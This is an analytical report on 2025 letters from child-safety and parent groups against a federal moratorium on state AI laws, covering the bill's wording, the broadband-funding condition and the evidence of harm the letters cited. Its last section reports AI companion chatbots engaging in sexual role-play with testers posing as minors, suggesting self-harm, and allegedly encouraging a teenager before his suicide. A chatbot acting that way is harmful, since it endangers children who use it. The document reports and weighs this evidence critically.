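# Child-safety and parent groups' 2025 letters against federal preemption of state AI laws

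## The moratorium and the letters written against it

In 2025 the US Congress came close to stopping the states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The proposal, soon known as the moratorium, was part of a very large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it from the bill on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Between May and December, groups that work on children's online safety wrote a series of letters, first against the moratorium and then against attempts to bring it back by other routes. Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led most of them. The first letters went to the leaders of Congress and the last to President Donald Trump.

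Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress usually preempts by replacing state rules with a federal one. It can also set a minimum standard that displaces weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place, which is called floor preemption. The moratorium would have halted state enforcement without supplying a federal rule of either kind. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the nearest precedent for this dispute in digital privacy, where states passed laws to fill a federal gap, Republicans in Congress pressed to override the resulting patchwork, and disagreement over preemption blocked recent attempts at a national privacy law.

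The bill was H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", and it moved under a procedure called reconciliation. The American Hospital Association's *Budget Reconciliation 101* (2025) explains that senators cannot filibuster a reconciliation bill, so it needs only a simple majority, while most contested legislation needs three-fifths. The Senate's Byrd rule limits what such a bill may contain by letting senators object to "extraneous" provisions, roughly those that do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. A nonpartisan official, the parliamentarian, advises on which provisions are extraneous. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* counts 83 of these objections from 1985 through the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, of which 73 succeeded in whole or in part.

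A ban on enforcing state laws is hard to present as a budget item, so the Senate tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a federal fund of about $42 billion that gives states grants for high-speed internet. Making a state's broadband money depend on its not regulating AI turned the moratorium into a condition on spending.

### From the House committee to the Senate floor

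The House Energy and Commerce Committee's text was public by May 12, when Common Sense Media issued its *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years* (2025). The committee passed the text on May 14, and the full House passed it on May 22. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a Senate version on June 5.

Accounts of that version differ. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that favoured the measure, described it as a condition on BEAD funding and reported that the parliamentarian had cleared it on Saturday, June 21. The Center for American Progress, which opposed it, thought the draft mentioned BEAD only in passing and was in substance still a free-standing ban. The parliamentarian apparently came to share some of that doubt, because according to Encode AI (2025) she went back on her first ruling and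 made the drafters say more clearly that the condition applied only to new money. By June 23 Axios (2025) had seen text that used the term "temporary pause" instead of "moratorium", and on June 25 the committee published a rewrite under that name, with $500 million of added BEAD funding. Encode and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still believed that a state taking any of the $500 million would put its share of the original fund at risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Cantwell accused Cruz of holding the whole $42 billion "hostage".

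Late on June 29 Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five, with a qualified exemption for child-safety and some other state laws. Blackburn abandoned it on June 30 and joined Cantwell, Susan Collins and Ed Markey in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment at around 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reports that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment.

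### The groups behind the letters

Common Sense Media is the largest and best known of the lead signers. It rates films, games and apps for parents, and reports an audience of more than 150 million users and 1.4 million educators a year (Common Sense Media, 2025). It led four of the six letters described below and signed the other two. It also helped coordinate a petition to the Senate that had more than 60,000 signatures by June 17, according to its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025).

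Encode, also called Encode AI and formerly Encode Justice, is an AI policy advocacy group and the only one of the original four leads that focuses mainly on AI. It led the same four letters and signed the other two, as did the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy organisation. Fairplay campaigns for legal limits on what technology companies may do to children. Before the moratorium, its main cause in Congress was the Kids Online Safety Act. *Over 400 Groups Urge Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* shows that these organisations, again including Common Sense Media, were already practised at gathering long lists of signatories. Fairplay led three of the letters and signed two more, but it did not sign the June 30 letter, which responded to a compromise less than a day old. Its absence is more likely due to the short notice than to disagreement, since it had led a letter three days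 earlier and was a lead again in July.

ParentsTogether Action played a smaller part than its size might suggest. It describes itself as parent-led and claims to reach more than 60 million parents and caregivers; its sister charity, ParentsTogether, which publishes news for families, puts its own audience at 2.5 million. ParentsTogether Action signed both June letters, the July letter and the November letter, each time as one name in a long alphabetical list, but not the December letter to the President. It also seems to have run its own campaign, with an online form through which parents could write to Washington against federal interference with AI safety laws. There is little evidence of this campaign beyond a petition of December 15, 2025, *Protect state AI safety laws from federal interference*, which had one signature. The petition directs readers to the form and names ParentsTogether,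 Design It For Us and the Heat Initiative as sponsors.

| Date (2025) | Sent to | Lead signers | Number | Target | Central request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Congressional leaders | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | 77 | House committee's ten-year moratorium | Oppose the provision |
| June 27 | Party leaders of both chambers | Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media, Young People's Alliance | 140+ | Senate version tied to BEAD | Vote to strike it |
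| June 30 | Senate leaders and all senators | Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Over 130 | Blackburn–Cruz amendment | Strike the moratorium from the bill |
| July, undated | Party leaders of both chambers | Common Sense Media, Encode, National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Young People's Alliance, Fairplay | About 175 | A revival by new bill or through the AI Action Plan | No moratorium in any form; let states go on enforcing |
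| November 19 | Party leaders and heads of the armed services committees | None; Demand Progress convened it | 250+ | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Reject it; federal protections and state power together |
| December 5 | President Trump | None marked; Institute for Family Studies heads the list | 22 | A planned executive order against state AI laws | Do not sign; build a federal standard that leaves states free |

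The July letter was written after the July 1 vote, which its signers look back on, and before July 23, when the White House published the AI Action Plan they call "forthcoming".

The June 27 list has about 140 entries, but a few are not organisations, and one reads only "Social Psychologist and Author". The Institute for Family Studies, a research group on marriage and family life, introduced the December letter in *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025) as the work of "several dozen" groups, then printed 22 names. The same organisations recur from list to list, so the totals cannot be added together. The totals measure how many advocates a few conveners could reach at short notice, which was a good many by the end of June.

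### Who signed

People who seldom sign anything together signed these letters. Foundations set up by parents who lost a child are among the most frequent signers. The Becca Schmill Foundation, for instance, signed both June letters, the July letter and the December one. ParentsSOS, an alliance of such families, signed those four and the November letter. Many of these parents first campaigned about social media. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026) describes one who took up the cause when Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok were the platforms of concern and ChatGPT was less than a year old. Some parents wrote their own letters. Futurism reported that Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after a long involvement with a chatbot, sent one to Senator Ashley Moody of Florida. On the day of the June 30 letter, Americans for Responsible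 Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, offered to put people in touch with "parent survivors" (MacKenzie, *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*).

Anti-trafficking organisations such as Shared Hope International and the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women make up another large bloc. The June 27 list also includes socially conservative groups, such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council, and a newsletter called Dear Christian Parent. The American Federation of Teachers, the school superintendents' association, Public Citizen and the NAACP are on the same list. The NAACP signed both June letters but not the July or November letters.

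Three days later, on June 30, the mix of signers was different and included Consumer Reports, Greenpeace, disability-rights groups and four organisations of musicians and composers. The musicians had a direct interest because the coalition thought the compromise would endanger Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI copies of their voices and likenesses. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from advanced AI, also signed. State laws on chatbots for teenagers are a small part of what such groups worry about, but a ban on enforcing state AI laws would also have applied to the laws they wanted.

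The November letter came from a different organiser, Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that had been running a parallel series of letters on behalf of civil-rights and consumer organisations since the spring. It wrote to the House on May 19 (NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) is a copy of that letter), to the Senate in June, and to Trump on July 23. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), dated November 19, reuses whole sentences from the June letter, which Demand Progress (2025) published. It opens with examples from hiring, housing, healthcare, policing and financial services, and later lists sexualised chatbot conversations with minors as one of several documented harms. All five child-safety and youth groups signed, but its 250 names do not amount to 250 endorsements of a children's campaign.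 The December 5 letter, addressed to a Republican president, has a short list of signatories, almost all child-safety and family organisations, several of them conservative. Neither the teachers' union nor Demand Progress signed it.

### What they asked for

On May 21, the coalition asked lawmakers to oppose the provision. It objected that Congress would wipe out state laws "without putting new federal protections in place", leaving AI companies with "no rules, no accountability, and total control". It cited laws such as those on AI companions (chatbots designed or used as friends or romantic partners) and on the algorithms that recommend posts and videos to teenagers.

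By June 27 the signers had revised the letter to fit the Senate's version and made its wording more careful. They changed the claim that the provision would wipe out "all" existing and future state AI laws to "virtually all". They also replaced "any AI-related legislation" with "any AI-specific protections" in describing what it would block, an acknowledgement that the bill exempted some laws of general application. They added a passage on BEAD. Encode's press release the next day discusses the change to BEAD in Encode's own words but quotes the letter in its May wording, including the reference to the House committee's text, so anyone who knows the June letter only through the release will take it for a reprint of the May letter.

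The June 30 letter again asked senators to strike the moratorium and mostly argued that the new exemption would fail to protect the laws it named. In a separate statement that day, Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, complained that the senators had written the compromise "without our input" (Common Sense Media (2025)).

After the Senate voted to strike the moratorium clause, the July signers had to say what they supported. They opposed "any effort to impose a moratorium on state AI laws" and listed seven requirements for AI safety, including risk-based audits, testing before and after release, stronger privacy law, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. They welcomed federal action but wrote that it "must not come at the expense of states' constitutional authority". An opinion piece in The Hill after the vote made a similar case for national leadership alongside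 state law. In November the wording was "both meaningful federal protections and the ability of their states to lead".

The December letter came closest to offering the White House a bargain. Its signers told Trump that they understood his concern about a patchwork of state laws, and warned of a gap in accountability "if we handcuff state laws without passing strong federal ones". Read alone, that sentence implies that strong federal rules might justify some preemption. The Institute for Family Studies said nearly as much in its introduction, which described its record as opposing preemption "without a federal standard in place". The letter makes its request twice, and only the second version protects the states' power to legislate. The first asks for "a robust federal standard for child safety and AI", and the second adds "that does not tie the hands of states from legislating on future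 threats". The addition made the request something close to floor preemption, while a president could have met the first version with a single national rule that overrode everything the states had done.

In July, Demand Progress and its allies told Trump in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), "Bluntly, there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium." The child-safety groups never put it that flatly, and by the end of the year their case depended a good deal on what would count as a strong federal law. In March 2026 some of them, including ParentsTogether Action, Encode and the Young People's Alliance, were among the signers of a letter rejecting H.R. 7757, a House bill meant to protect young people, as too weak. "Every provision we fought for has been stripped or disclaimed," they wrote in the letter, which The Tech Oversight Project (2026) published.

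## What the moratorium's wording would have done to state child-safety laws

The coalition's main legal claim was that the moratorium would disable the state laws that protect children from AI. How accurate that was depends on the kind of law and the version of the bill. The relevant versions are the House-passed text, the Senate text tied to BEAD, and the Blackburn–Cruz amendment.

The clearest examples are New York's and California's laws on AI companions. The moratorium would have covered both, because it barred states from enforcing new AI laws as well as old ones. New York enacted its law in May 2025 as part of the state budget, and it took effect that November. It requires companies that run AI companions to tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The companies must also have a way to detect suicidal statements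 and refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243 was still a bill when the Senate voted on the moratorium. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It has similar rules on disclosure and suicide, adds duties towards users the company knows are minors, and lets injured users sue.

The moratorium would have affected different kinds of state law in quite different ways. An ordinary product-liability claim, such as Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, rests on law that applies to every manufacturer. A criminal ban on AI-made images of child sexual abuse names AI but punishes the person who makes or keeps the images.

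### The House text

Section 43201(c) of the House bill would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the full section. The bill broadly defined an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that used AI "in whole or in part", and an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A companion chatbot is plainly an AI system under this definition. So is a social media feed that uses machine learning to rank posts, so the letters' signers had good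 grounds for including recommendation algorithms among the things states could no longer regulate.

The moratorium's exemptions were badly drafted. One part covered laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to make AI easier to deploy. Another covered laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, whether on design, performance, data handling or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. A third part limited fees. Because the drafters joined these parts with "and", a law had to meet all of them to be exempt, if the text is read literally. A consumer-protection statute would fail the first part because its primary purpose is not to make AI easier to deploy.

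Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, read the parts as separate exceptions. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), they wrote that states could keep using their laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and product defects. The drafters probably intended this reading, because on the literal reading the words about generally applicable law would have almost no effect. Frazier and Thierer also pointed out that courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so.

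New York's law would not have survived on either reading, because it requires AI products to behave in certain ways and puts no such duty on comparable products without AI. SB 243 would have failed for the same reason, and its right to sue is also a form of civil liability aimed at AI. Garcia's claim would probably have survived under Frazier and Thierer's reading.

The criminal ban would have survived under a separate exemption for any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carries a criminal penalty. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the House added this exemption before passing the bill by 215 votes to 214. The exemption did not cover civil remedies. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* pointed out this gap, citing a California law that makes social media platforms take down sexually explicit deepfakes. A prosecutor could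 still have charged the person who made such an image, but California could not have made the platform remove it.

### The Senate text tied to broadband money

The Senate text of June 5, which the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints, kept the House's operative words and, in substance, its definitions. The ban now applied to any "eligible entity", the BEAD program's term for a state or territory that can receive its grants. The drafters dropped the requirement that a general law treat AI in the same manner as comparable systems and exempted requirements under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Common law, which judges develop through their decisions, includes most rules on negligence and defective products, so a claim like Garcia's would have been safer under this text than under the House's.

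The Senate version dropped the House bill's exemption for criminal penalties. Cantwell's summary, which covered both versions, still said that criminal laws on deepfakes would survive. That was right for the House bill but doubtful for the Senate's. A state that banned all child abuse images, however made, could have called its ban generally applicable. A state with a separate offence for AI-made images would have had to argue that punishing a person over an image does not regulate the software. That seems a decent argument, but states would not have needed it under the House bill.

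The revised text that Cruz published later in June also would not have exempted state laws written for AI companions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* said participating states could keep their "tech-neutral laws", but such a law is not tech-neutral because it applies to a specific technology.

### The Blackburn–Cruz amendment

The June 29 compromise rewrote the exemption for general laws to include examples, such as laws on "child online safety", "child sexual abuse material" and the use of a person's voice or likeness. The list ended with a body of common law "that may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI systems, so as to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law. Cantwell quoted the clause in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium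 Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*.

If the words about burden apply to everything on the list, a child-safety law is exempt only when it does not burden AI too much. Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought this reading was more likely in *The AI Moratorium* (2025), which they published the night the text came out. They relied partly on a comma that separates the phrase from the list before it, though the copy in Cantwell's press release omits this comma. They also argued that common law is general by nature and so unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, which means the phrase would have little effect if it applied only to common law. They admitted that such trailing phrases "always vex courts".

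The June 30 letter read the wording the same way and applied that reading to child-safety laws. The signers wrote that legislators had passed many of these laws in response to new problems that AI and algorithms created, so the laws "burden AI systems by design" and fall outside the exemption meant for them. New York's law is an example, since only companies that run AI companions have to comply with it. On this view, the exemption would protect only child-safety laws that placed little or no burden on AI in particular.

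The argument is strong, but a law can burden AI by design without burdening it unduly. "Disproportionate" could mean heavier than the burden on other technologies, as Arnold and Bullock assumed, or out of proportion to the law's purpose. The clause's closing words, about carrying out that purpose, fit the second meaning rather well. California could have argued in court that a periodic notice and a referral to a crisis line cost little and serve an obvious purpose, and it might have won.

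A state would still have had to defend its law in court, quite possibly against the companies themselves. In a companion commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded that private parties could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing a forbidden law. They relied on the wording of the ban and on *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, a 1992 Supreme Court case about a similar ban on state regulation of airlines. The signers' prediction that the compromise would tie up state laws in litigation is therefore more likely to have been right than their prediction that the laws would lose.

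The compromise also made claims like Garcia's less secure. Common law is the item on the list nearest to the burden phrase, so the phrase applies to it whether or not it applies to the rest. The AFL-CIO trade union federation made this objection in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, and called the amendment "dangerously worse" than the original in that respect. A company would still have had to show that an ordinary negligence or product-liability rule was an undue burden, and perhaps also that a private family's lawsuit counts as a state enforcing a law, both of which would have been difficult.

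| State law | House text | Senate text of June 5 | Blackburn–Cruz amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and suicide-response duties for AI companions | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Possibly exempt as child online safety, if the burden is acceptable |
| Ordinary product-liability claim | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if the burden is acceptable |
| Criminal ban on AI-made abuse images | Allowed | Uncertain if the ban singles out AI | Subject matter listed as exempt, probably with the same burden test |

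### Thierer's reply and Cantwell's list

In the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, Thierer wrote that critics had misread the compromise, because the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable law and the new language only named some examples. He accused some opponents of trying to "scare people" with talk of loopholes. He worried instead that states would stretch the exemption and regulate AI "without calling it such".

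Thierer had a good case on general law, at least if the "and" in the House version is treated as a drafting slip. The letters' signers sometimes wrote as though AI companies would face "no rules," but under every version the companies would still have faced federal law and, in all likelihood, most ordinary consumer-protection and product-liability law. He did not explain, however, why the words "undue or disproportionate burden" were there if they changed nothing. His point also gives supporters of AI companion laws no reassurance, because those laws single out AI, and the moratorium he was defending was meant to stop states from doing that.

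Frazier and Thierer answered such people by saying that states could write their laws in technology-neutral terms. Instead of a law against AI discrimination in lending, for example, a state might strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems". That example is a poor one, because automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium put off limits. The advice works for some requirements in companion laws but not others. A state could require any service that holds conversations with the public, whether staffed by humans or machines, to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, but it could not write a neutral version of the duty to disclose that the user is talking to a machine.

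Cantwell included chatbot disclosure laws in her list of laws at risk because they are "only directed to AI systems". She lists a Maine law of June 12, 2025, against passing off a chatbot as a human, a Minnesota proposal to keep minors off recreational companion chatbots, and a North Carolina bill that would give chatbot platforms a duty of loyalty to their users. She describes a New York rule on suicide hotlines as a proposal, although New York had enacted such a duty in May. All of these belong on the list. Her claim about "thousands of pending lawsuits" against social media companies is weaker, because many such suits rely on general law and a judge would have to accept the burden argument before dismissing them. Including state robocall laws, one of them from 1981, is a stretch, because a machine that dials numbers and plays a recording does not obviously make the "predictions, recommendations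 or decisions" that the federal definition of AI requires.

For less obvious cases, nobody could have known in advance how the moratorium would apply. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) wrote in December that experts still disagreed about what “generally applicable” covers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans copying an artist's voice by any technology, so its text doesn't single out AI, but legislators passed it because of AI. State laws on addictive feeds may raise the same problem. Bullock found no court decisions that did much to clarify the phrase.

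### Where the signers went further than the text

On June 27 the coalition wrote that the provision would "wipe out virtually all existing and future state AI laws". No version repealed any law or stopped a legislature from passing one. Cantwell's summary made this clear and added, reasonably, that few states would pass laws they could not enforce. The larger problem with the coalition's claim is that the ban no longer applied to every state by then. The June 5 text had covered all eligible entities, but Bullock and Arnold read the revised version as binding only states that accepted new money. The claim described the House bill much more accurately than the Senate bill the coalition was opposing.

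The June 30 letter said the compromise "requires states to prove" that their laws impose no undue burden. Cantwell made the same claim and extended it to school districts, parents and consumers. The clause she quoted sets a standard but doesn't assign the burden of proof. Normally, a company that claims federal law displaces a state law has to prove it, although a court might have put the burden on a state relying on an exemption. The Senate text of June 5 did require states to certify to the federal government that they were complying with the ban, a weaker requirement than proving each law's effects in court.

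### How much broadband money was at stake

How free a state was to refuse the moratorium depended on how much federal money it would lose. Cruz described the program as optional, saying that only states that wanted a share of $500 million in new BEAD money would have to accept the ban. Cantwell thought the whole $42.45 billion was at risk. They were still arguing about it on June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*.

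The dispute was about the word "obligate", which means to commit money formally to a recipient. The federal government had already obligated BEAD money to the states, but the states had not yet obligated it to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell used Utah as her example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. Utah had an allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. She argued that the bill would freeze that money until Utah certified that it was complying with the moratorium, even if the state never asked for new money.

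Bullock and Arnold read the funding condition more narrowly, as applying only to money made available after the bill became law. But the bill also changed BEAD's general rules on taking money back. It let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that was not complying, without limiting this to the new money. A state that accepted a few million dollars of new money and was later found to be enforcing a forbidden law, even by mistake, could therefore lose its entire allocation. Bullock and Arnold saw some danger even for states that took no new money, because if the department withdrew their old money for another reason, such as poor performance, it could attach the moratorium when it paid the money out again.

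Bullock and Arnold's reading seems the best of the three. On that reading, states could choose whether to join Cruz's program, but breaking its terms after joining would be very expensive. Much would have depended on how officials used their discretion, and Democratic staff pointed out to Axios that Arielle Roth, the nominee to run the responsible agency, had worked for Cruz. The coalition was more careful than Cantwell. Its June 27 letter warned only that a state accepting some of the $500 million could lose its original allocation, which is what Bullock and Arnold found.

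### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare companies from following fifty different sets of rules. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. (Thierer later wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws", but most bills never become law.) DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) reports that Representative Laurel Lee said in the House committee's debate that big companies might cope with a patchwork of laws but small, innovative ones could not. Thierer also said that state overregulation would make it harder for American firms to compete with China.

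Frazier and Thierer also answered the complaint that Congress was removing state rules without supplying federal ones. They wrote that Congress had done so before, with good results. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred states from keeping companies out of the telecommunications business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 blocked certain state taxes on online commerce. In both cases Congress left existing general law to deal with any harm. The child-safety groups drew the opposite lesson from a later period, citing ten years of social media in their June 27 letter as proof of the harm that delay in regulating a new technology can do.

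The patchwork of state laws does burden companies, but that is a weak reason for blocking AI companion laws. Frazier and Thierer's main example was a pair of bills in New York and Illinois that would impose separate reporting and audit rules on AI developers, which could strain a small firm. New York's companion law and California's SB 243, however, overlap so much that a company could satisfy most of both with one set of notices and one suicide protocol. Minnesota's proposed ban on recreational use by minors would be harder to fit into one national product. The argument about competing with China has little to do with any of these measures, since referring users to a crisis line does not slow the development of better AI.

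In its June 30 letter, the coalition replied that the compromise would leave "the patchwork intact". With only $500 million to share out, many states with AI laws and healthy budgets would turn the money down, and the ban would bind only a few poorer states. This is a good objection to the Senate's approach, though not to the House's, which would have bound every state. It is also hard to reconcile with the same groups' claim three days earlier that the ban would wipe out virtually all state AI laws, since it could hardly do that if many states declined the money.

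The objection depends on how much BEAD funding states would have lost by refusing the moratorium. An equal share of $500 million would be about $10 million a state, and California would hardly have given up SB 243 for that. If Cantwell was right and states stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars, most of them would probably have accepted the moratorium, and Cruz would have had something close to the national rule he wanted.

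## The evidence of harm to children that the letters cited

The coalition wanted to keep state AI laws because it believed AI was already hurting children. It made that case in one paragraph of its June 27 letter, with links to five sources: a survey about schools, a newspaper investigation, an opinion article, a set of product tests and a study of TikTok. Most of these sources support claims close to the letter's, though the letter's wording is usually a little stronger.

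### AI-made sexual images in schools

The paragraph's only statistic is that 15% of high school students "reported knowing a classmate who had been victimized" by AI-made sexual images. It comes from *In Deep Trouble* by Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit. Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12 online, as well as about 1,000 teachers and 1,000 parents, using quotas and weights to match the national population. The 15% had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake) that depicted someone associated with their school and was shared in the previous school year.

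Students who had heard about an image did not necessarily know the victim, who might also have been a teacher. Of those students, 79% said the image showed a student, or about 12% of all students. The letter's "millions of kids" also comes from CDT, which calculated that 15% of the country's 15.3 million public high school students is 2.3 million. But a whole school can hear about one image, so the number of victims is probably far smaller.

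Other surveys suggest the problem is not rare. Thorn, a child-protection technology group that also signed the June 27 letter, found that more than one in ten students knew of peers who had made deepfake nudes, according to The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024). Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* reports that nearly one in five teenagers had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's tip line received reports of 4,700 AI-generated child abuse images in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to PBS News. Some of that rise may come from companies looking harder, but it is so steep that the signers' word "explosion" seems fair.

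### Test conversations with chatbots

The signers also wrote that companion apps were "pushing sexual content on children and encouraging them to self-harm". As evidence of the sexual content, they linked to a Wall Street Journal investigation by Jeff Horwitz, published on April 26, 2025. The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) cited the investigation in a letter to Meta the next month. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, testers posing as 13- to 17-year-olds held hundreds of conversations over several months with Meta's chatbots on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* reports that both Meta's official chatbot and user-made ones joined in sexual role-play and sometimes steered towards it. Some did so in the voices of well-known actors. Fortune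 (2025) reported that Meta's own staff had raised concerns, and that the company changed the chatbots after the article came out.

The word "pushing" is accurate for the conversations that a chatbot steered towards sex, but too strong for those the tester led. Jackson (2025) wrote in *Meta's AI Chatbots Using Celebrities' Voices Had Explicit Chats With Reporters* that a few targeted prompts were enough to get an explicit reply. For self-harm, the signers linked to a November 2024 opinion article in The New York Times, which is weak support for a factual claim. Their next link was to a better source.

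The next link was to Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), a press release of April 30 about tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion products. It reports that testers received replies suggesting self-harm, and the letter took the phrase "easily circumvented" from its first finding. The signers called this "recent reports", but it is a single release from one of the letter's lead signers, which was then backing companion bills in California and New York. The tests are still useful because Common Sense Media ran them with a Stanford mental-health lab, and the Journal's reporters had seen similar behaviour in a different company's products.

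Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI describes tests on accounts modelled on teenagers and adults, in which testers tried to draw out sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation, abuse and encouragement of self-harm. Character.AI refused many of their prompts on the teenage accounts. In voice mode, however, some testers found that the safeguards seemed to disappear, and a chatbot would engage in sexual behaviour with a user who had explicitly said they were 14. In another test, a tester posing as a 17-year-old began the role-play by casting the chatbot as a "mean teacher", so that example is evidence that the chatbot failed to refuse a user's prompt.

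Conversations like these show that a product can produce harmful replies and that its safeguards can fail. That is serious in a product sold to children, even if most conversations are harmless. But testers look for failures, so their results don't show how often an ordinary 14-year-old would encounter one or how it would affect the child. The results also go out of date. In tests published that November, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still often failed to recognise other signs of mental illness.

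### What Amnesty found on TikTok

The letter cited Amnesty International for its claim that recommendation systems were "feeding videos about eating disorders and self-harm to users". *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) describes the experiment behind this claim. Amnesty and two technical partners set up 40 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya, and ran each for just under an hour a day over ten days. The accounts did not search for, like or follow anything, but they watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a preset list. Some accounts had lists of mental-health terms, while a comparison group had ordinary interests such as comedy and travel. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts, which left 31 to analyse.

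After five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to the accounts with an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the volume that the comparison accounts received. In a sample of 540 videos, reviewers classed 17% as potentially harmful on the first day and 44% on the tenth. Amnesty thought its sample too small for statistical tests. It also defined "potentially harmful" broadly, including videos of people talking about their own depression without romanticising it, because it was concerned with what happens when such videos fill a feed. Videos tagged with the darkest terms were scarce. Halfway through, five of the American accounts began to rewatch only those videos, but they made up less than 1% of recommendations for four of the five, and the share of mental-health videos in the feeds fell.

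The signers were right about self-harm, and Amnesty International has since strengthened the point. *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports that TikTok showed French test accounts videos romanticising suicide within three to four hours. On eating disorders, the signers cited the wrong study, since the Amnesty study they cited only mentioned other groups' findings. The larger problem is their statement that recommendation algorithms are "driving a generational mental health crisis", because automated accounts can record what TikTok shows but not how it affects young people's mental health. Amnesty also spoke to more than 300 young people in Kenya and the Philippines, some of whom said that their feeds made them feel worse, but it cautioned that it is difficult to attribute a person's condition to any one factor.

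### Megan Garcia's letter and lawsuit

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. Dupré's *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots* quotes her letter to Senator Ashley Moody. Garcia wrote that she knew "firsthand the dangers that American families will face" if AI products continued without guardrails, and that pending state bills were "not incompatible with AI innovation". She warned that the moratorium would leave families unprotected by removing ways to hold AI companies accountable.

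Garcia had sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. According to the suit, Setzer first used the app soon after his 14th birthday, in April 2023, and his mental health then declined steeply. Garcia alleges that the company's chatbots abused him sexually and emotionally, and that his attachment to them caused a ten-month breakdown. In a conversation before his death, Setzer spoke of wanting to "come home" to a chatbot he had begun to treat as a romantic partner, and Garcia says the chatbot encouraged him.

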